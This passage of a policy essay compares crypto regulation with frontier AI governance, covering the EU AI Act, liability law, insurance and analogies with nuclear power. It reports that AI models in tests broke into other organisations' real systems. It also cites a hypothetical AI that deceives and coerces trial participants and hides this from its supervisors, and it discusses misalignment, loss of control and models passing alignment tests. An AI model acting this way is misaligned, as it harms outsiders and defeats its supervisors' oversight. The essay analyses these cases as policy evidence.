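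Some AI developers threatened to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users a model that could process images, and in 2025 it refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how developers can meet their duties under the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Like Tether and Kraken, companies mostly went no further than withholding a product.

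Companies did get the act weakened without leaving. Its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. Paech warns that systems in use before the new deadlines will escape the rules, so the delay exempts more of them. Fear of companies leaving probably wasn't the main cause. The European Commission said the technical standards were not ready, and the business leaders who publicly asked for a pause in 2025 included the heads of Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, whose companies are firmly rooted in Europe.

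The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

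Few officials are available to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would give a developer a much stronger reason to leave than a request for information does.

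## Where do AI's risks to third parties make the comparison misleading?

Most people who lost money in crypto had bought tokens or left them with an exchange. Crypto also hurt people who owned none, through ransomware, theft, mining and bank failures, but the worst misuse of AI could do far more damage to outsiders. This difference strengthens the case for setting rules for frontier AI before harm occurs, and it makes crypto's lessons about disclosure, lawsuits and learning from collapses less applicable. It has much less effect on the odds that Congress will pass such rules.

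### Crypto's victims who owned no crypto

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers and demand payment, nearly always in crypto. Chainalysis, a company that traces blockchain payments, counted about $1.25 billion in ransoms in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Those totals leave out most of the harm. In February 2024 a gang shut down Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for American hospitals and pharmacies. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million and reported costs of about $3 billion that year, and for weeks many clinics could not collect what insurers owed them.

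The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in crypto from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In 2024, United Nations experts said they were investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on crypto companies, worth about $3 billion. The proceeds reportedly helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. Those weapons put North Korea's neighbours at risk, although the money was stolen from the exchanges.

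Crypto mining raised other people's electricity bills. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that it used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. Economists who studied upstate New York found that mining cost households and small businesses there more than $200 million a year.

Banks were a fourth route by which crypto's failures harmed third parties. Silvergate, which specialised in crypto companies, lost about two-thirds of those companies' deposits in the last three months of 2022, after FTX failed, and announced in March 2023 that it would close. Regulators shut Signature Bank, which had also courted crypto firms, four days later. Signature's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $2.5 billion, which other banks have to replace. Crypto was only part of the cause, since rising interest rates had weakened many banks and Silicon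 Valley Bank had collapsed two days before Signature closed.

Harm to outsiders gave officials a stronger reason to act, but it did not make their actions last. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' tokens to hide their origin, saying North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law did not cover self-running code that nobody owns, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

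### What AI could do to people who never use it

AI has already harmed third parties. A test led OpenAI's models to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet.

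Deliberate attackers could do more harm with the same abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The most striking evidence is a December 5 joint statement in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a routine software patch cannot fix them, and anyone relying on the affected methods will have to replace those methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, described attacks on two other algorithms, but those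 attacks did not affect any system in use. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the newer findings were valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, built on different mathematics, were unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. If someone less careful had found the weaknesses first, the victims could have included people who had never used a chatbot. Crypto investors have already suffered a milder harm, since Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news, according to Bloomingbit (December 2026).

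Evidence about biological weapons is much thinner. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous chemical and biological requests. The company revised its past assessment for the worse but still rated the risk no higher than "low." The gap is evidence of a weak safeguard, not of whether anyone exploited it. Loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it, is even harder to measure. Anthropic raised its estimate of that kind of risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report.

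These risks weaken the crypto lesson about disclosure. Stablecoin issuers must publish their reserves, and CLARITY would make token founders publish their plans, because a buyer who reads the documents can decide not to buy. The victims of an AI-assisted attack have no such choice. Disclosure can still help regulators, journalists and the developer's own staff press for changes.

### When should rules come before harm?

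The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell worked out when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four considerations:

| Consideration | Crypto exchange | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The firm knows its own books, but regulators know the right precautions, such as separate customer accounts. Rules can work. | The firm knows more, and nobody is sure of the right precautions. This favours liability. |
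| Could the firm pay for the harm? | Often not, as with FTX. This favours rules. | Not for a catastrophe. This favours rules. |
| Would the firm face a lawsuit? | Usually, because customers know who held their money. This favours liability. | Perhaps not, if a criminal used the model and left few traces. This favours rules. |
| Which costs less to run? | Rules cost more, because regulators must supervise many firms. | There are few firms to supervise, but experts are scarce. This could go either way. |

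Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits miss some of the harm.

The consideration that matters most for AI is that a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $100 billion to lose has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected cost is only $100 million because it can lose no more than it has. Its financial incentive to prevent the harm is therefore a tenth of the expected cost to society. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any firm that could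 cause more damage than it could pay for.

Whether this changes its behaviour depends on what safety costs. Suppose the company can buy three precautions, each of which halves the remaining risk:

| Precaution | Cost a year | Risk falls to | Expected harm avoided | Company's expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | 0.05% | $500 million | $50 million |
| Second | $100 million | 0.025% | $250 million | $25 million |
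| Third | $400 million | 0.0125% | $125 million | $12.5 million |

The company buys the first safety measure because it costs $20 million and saves the company $50 million. The second costs $100 million and prevents $250 million of expected harm, so society would want it too, but the company doesn't buy it because it would save only $25 million. The third isn't worth its cost, even to society. The threat of lawsuits therefore reduces the risk but leaves it twice as high as it should be.

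In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) proved a general version of this. He also found that for firms that cannot pay in full, strict liability works less well than a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company above would buy the second precaution only if it had at least $400 billion to lose. If a court treated the first two precautions as reasonable care, buying both would free the company from liability, so having $200 billion to lose would be enough for it to buy them. But the court would have to know what reasonable care was, and that is the least settled part of AI safety.

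Unlimited liability does not ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. Japanese law puts no cap on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident. In 2016, the government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, roughly $190 billion at the time. The plant's owner, Tepco, could not have paid that much, and the state had taken control of the company in 2012.

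The arithmetic leaves out that a chief executive might fear prison or disgrace, or might not want to kill people. The largest developers may also have far more than $100 billion to lose, which narrows the gap. But much of a company's share price reflects profits it hasn't earned yet, and that value would vanish before victims could collect it. These points reduce the problem for harms in the tens of billions of dollars but do little about a pandemic.

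This weakens an apparent lesson of the Binance case, that a government can enforce its rules years late and still get results. Late enforcement can work when the offender can afford the penalty and the victims are still there to benefit from it.

### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts could close most of the gap without much advance regulation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability and compulsory insurance. It also proposes large punitive damages when a small accident suggests that a catastrophe could have happened, because no court can collect after the catastrophe itself.

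In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each participant, so that the company also pays for the risk of catastrophe.

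Under the proposal, a company that expects to pay for every accident would have a reason to look for better safety methods, whereas agency rules tend to require known ones. Weil also notes that a jury would judge the danger after seeing how the system failed, when it would know more than a regulator could have known beforehand.

The legal obstacles are considerable. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, as Weil concedes, and they dislike awards far above the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the harm or more would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's example uses a ratio of 200 to one. State judges or legislators could relax the recklessness requirement, but they couldn't overrule the Supreme Court on the ratio. The Court allowed for higher ratios when especially bad conduct caused only a small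 loss, and Weil's argument would have to rely on that exception.

Near misses also have to happen, and Weil admits that his plan fails if companies can be confident that they won't. In the earlier example, the company bears $100 million of a $1 billion expected cost, so punitive damages must supply the other $900 million a year. If a near miss has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year, the award must be $18 billion, which the company could pay. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the award must be $180 billion, which would bankrupt it. With these figures, the scheme can work fully only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. The accidents of 2026 suggest that small failures may well be that common for hacking, but nobody can say the same about engineered pandemics.

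A company might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and answers that damages should depend on how closely the small harm is related to the large one. A jury would then have to decide how closely they are related, which researchers disagree about.

Compulsory insurance would require a developer to persuade a cautious insurer that its model was safe, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, before releasing the model. Weil calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and advance regulation. Insurers would in effect decide who could operate, much as New York's regulator did under the BitLicense, and a small company that could not get a policy would be shut out.

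Shavell identified the main weakness of compulsory insurance, which is that it can make a firm less careful when the insurer cannot observe its precautions. He imagined a utility worth $200 million that had to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how often the utility inspects its equipment, the utility may cut inspections, because the insurer will pay for an accident and the premium will stay the same. Without insurance, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at risk. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion more formally. An insurer would have much more trouble checking whether an AI model has hidden aims than whether a factory has sprinklers.

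Insurers could not cover the largest risks either. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had somewhat more than $700 billion in capital in 2025, so a $1 trillion claim would have used up all of it.

Punitive damages based on a jury's guess about a catastrophe could also discourage useful work. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that when courts make mistakes, firms cannot predict what they will owe and do less of what society wants. Clear rules set in advance reduce that uncertainty for companies that comply, so they can encourage innovation. Crypto firms made a similar argument to the SEC for years.

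Weil himself notes that lawsuits also do little about foreign developers, state-backed hackers who steal a model, or a company that publishes its model and so pushes rivals to hurry. He would use direct regulation for some of these. He and advocates of advance rules disagree mainly about whether to rely more on liability or on such rules. His case for liability is good for small and medium harms, but only an advance rule can apply in time to harms that could bankrupt the developer and come without earlier warning.

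### Learning from a failure you cannot undo

Japan tightened its crypto rules after each of its two large exchange thefts, and those rules later protected FTX's Japanese customers. The thefts were painful, but they left the country intact and able to learn from them.

Some AI harms could not be undone. A pathogen that has spread cannot be recalled, and neither can a published model or a method for breaking encryption. With such a method, a spy agency could read encrypted messages it had recorded years earlier, whatever the senders did afterwards. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic separates reversible from irreversible threats and argues that safeguards would probably prevent the irreversible ones. If that argument is wrong, correcting it later would not undo the harm.

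This weakens the idea that governments can regulate lightly and tighten the rules after a collapse, but experience is still useful. The hacking accidents of 2026 harmed identifiable victims, who recovered, and developers changed their testing afterwards. The December disclosure shows that finding a danger early can give people time to prepare, if the finder reports it. The two companies warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, so the head start may be short.

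### Judging companies by their own evidence

Outsiders could see much of what happened in crypto because blockchains are public. Anybody could watch the supply of Luna multiply in May 2022. FTX's private accounts were an exception, and the run on the exchange began after the news site CoinDesk reported on its sister firm's balance sheet. Regulators also knew what to ask for, such as an accountant's count of the Treasury bills behind a stablecoin.

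A frontier model's dangers are visible mainly to the company that trained it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or censored it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change while the company reviewed their work. They thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing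 material that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public could tell.

Anthropic gave METR better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR received extensive private data and could say publicly if the company had removed anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had decided how much access to give METR, and that access clearly mattered.

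Outside scrutiny also helped indirectly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for signs that its models had reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic had acted in good faith but overlooked this break-in for seven months. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

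Crypto's licensing and stablecoin rules are a weaker guide to governing frontier AI because they assume that an inspector knows what a safe firm looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to pass them. An audit requirement would therefore be most useful if it forced companies to hand over raw evidence, since a certificate based on today's methods could reassure people more than it should.

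### Governments want the technology too

American officials debated crypto mainly as a financial product. Some valued stablecoins because issuers buy Treasury bills, but few thought national security depended on having better tokens than China.

AI is different because the same model that finds a weakness can help to fix it or exploit it, and governments have agencies that do both. In June 2026 intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away and urged organisations to use AI "deliberately to strengthen defense," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying. With the cryptographic weaknesses, the government chose to warn people to change their systems.

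This makes crypto's reversals a less reliable guide. The SEC dropped its cases because a new president liked the industry and no other part of the government badly needed them to continue. If a president tried to abandon oversight of frontier AI, security agencies that had come to depend on it would probably object. Those agencies might also oppose rules that slowed American developers, or agree to secret arrangements with the developers, as the confidential terms of the June 2026 review process already suggest. Crypto's record is little help in predicting which of these responses would prevail.

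### Two replies

Critics of advance rules are right that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether a rule is worth its cost depends on that likelihood. In the earlier example, a yearly chance of 0.001 percent makes the expected cost $10 million, so a rule costing $100 million a year is a waste. At 1 percent, the expected cost is $10 billion, and the same rule is a bargain. METR's two reviews found the risk low for models available in July, which is a reason to doubt that expensive restrictions were justified then.

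But uncertainty does not favour waiting as much as the critics suppose. Someone who thinks 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent are equally plausible should act as though the chance were about 0.37 percent, because the highest estimate dominates the average. The disagreement is therefore about whether the highest estimate is credible. Waiting for evidence is sensible unless the first failures could be large, in which case it is dangerous. Rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for incident reports and access for outside testers, are worth having across most of this range of estimates. A long delay or a ban needs a much stronger case and should depend on what the particular model can do.

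The same uncertainty affects Weil's proposal, since juries would need an estimate too. He replies that any effort to reduce AI risk, whether through regulation, subsidies or philanthropy, depends on such an estimate.

The critics' second reply is that a greater need for rules does not make Congress more likely to pass them, and they are largely right. More than a million Americans died of Covid-19. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress provided only a fraction of it. The benefits would have been enormous but spread across everyone, while the costs would have appeared in the next budget. Possible victims of an AI catastrophe are in a weaker political position than survivors of a real catastrophe.

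Some third parties do have lobbyists, however. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies know that cyberattacks cost them money. Banks won a ban on stablecoin issuers paying interest because they could see what they stood to lose, and they depend on cryptography at least as much as on deposits. They may press for a law that makes developers pay when their models help attackers. No comparable group is likely to lobby about biological weapons or loss of control, so Congress could easily write stricter rules for moderate harms than for the worst ones.

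### Would another industry be a better guide?

Drug regulation offers the clearest model of who should have to prove what. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test its product for safety. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir," which legally had to contain alcohol. An attorney general who can sue an AI developer for a misleading advertisement but not for a dangerous model is in much the same position. Congress required safety evidence in 1938. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, it also required companies to prove that their medicines worked and to get approval before selling them.

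The parallel with medicine is poor in other ways. A medicine mainly endangers the patient who takes it, and a trial can measure its effects because the drug stays the same. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, some of which its users discover after release, and a trial can't test for catastrophic harm by exposing volunteers to a small amount of it.

Aviation is a better guide to reporting accidents than to preventing a first disaster. Investigators study each crash and near miss, and manufacturers and airlines change their practices. Learning this way requires regular failures that are serious enough to investigate but small enough to survive. Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the companies it supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed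 within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI most closely in the harm it could cause. An accident would harm neighbours who never agreed to the risk and could cost more than the operator owned, and governments wanted the technology for defence. Congress required licences before construction, and in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators buy insurance and capped their liability. At first private insurers covered $60 million per accident and the government another $500 million, and victims could claim nothing beyond that total.

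Weil thinks this would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can compensate for weak liability with strict rules, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable model safe. He also blames the stricter rules that followed a 1974 reform for almost stopping the nuclear industry's growth. His first point is strong, because a cap on liability would remove one of the few incentives developers have to find better safety methods. His second point is a warning about badly designed rules, and it applies as much to the BitLicense as to nuclear power.

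The 1974 reform may be the most useful part of the precedent. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said the first job corrupted the second, and Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The leading frontier AI bills would all put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

Nuclear history is less useful for predicting how a strict AI law would get passed. Congress put atomic energy under government control in 1946, before any private nuclear company existed to lobby against it. The firms that would have to obey the AI law are already among the richest in the world, and in that respect they are more like Coinbase than the early nuclear industry.
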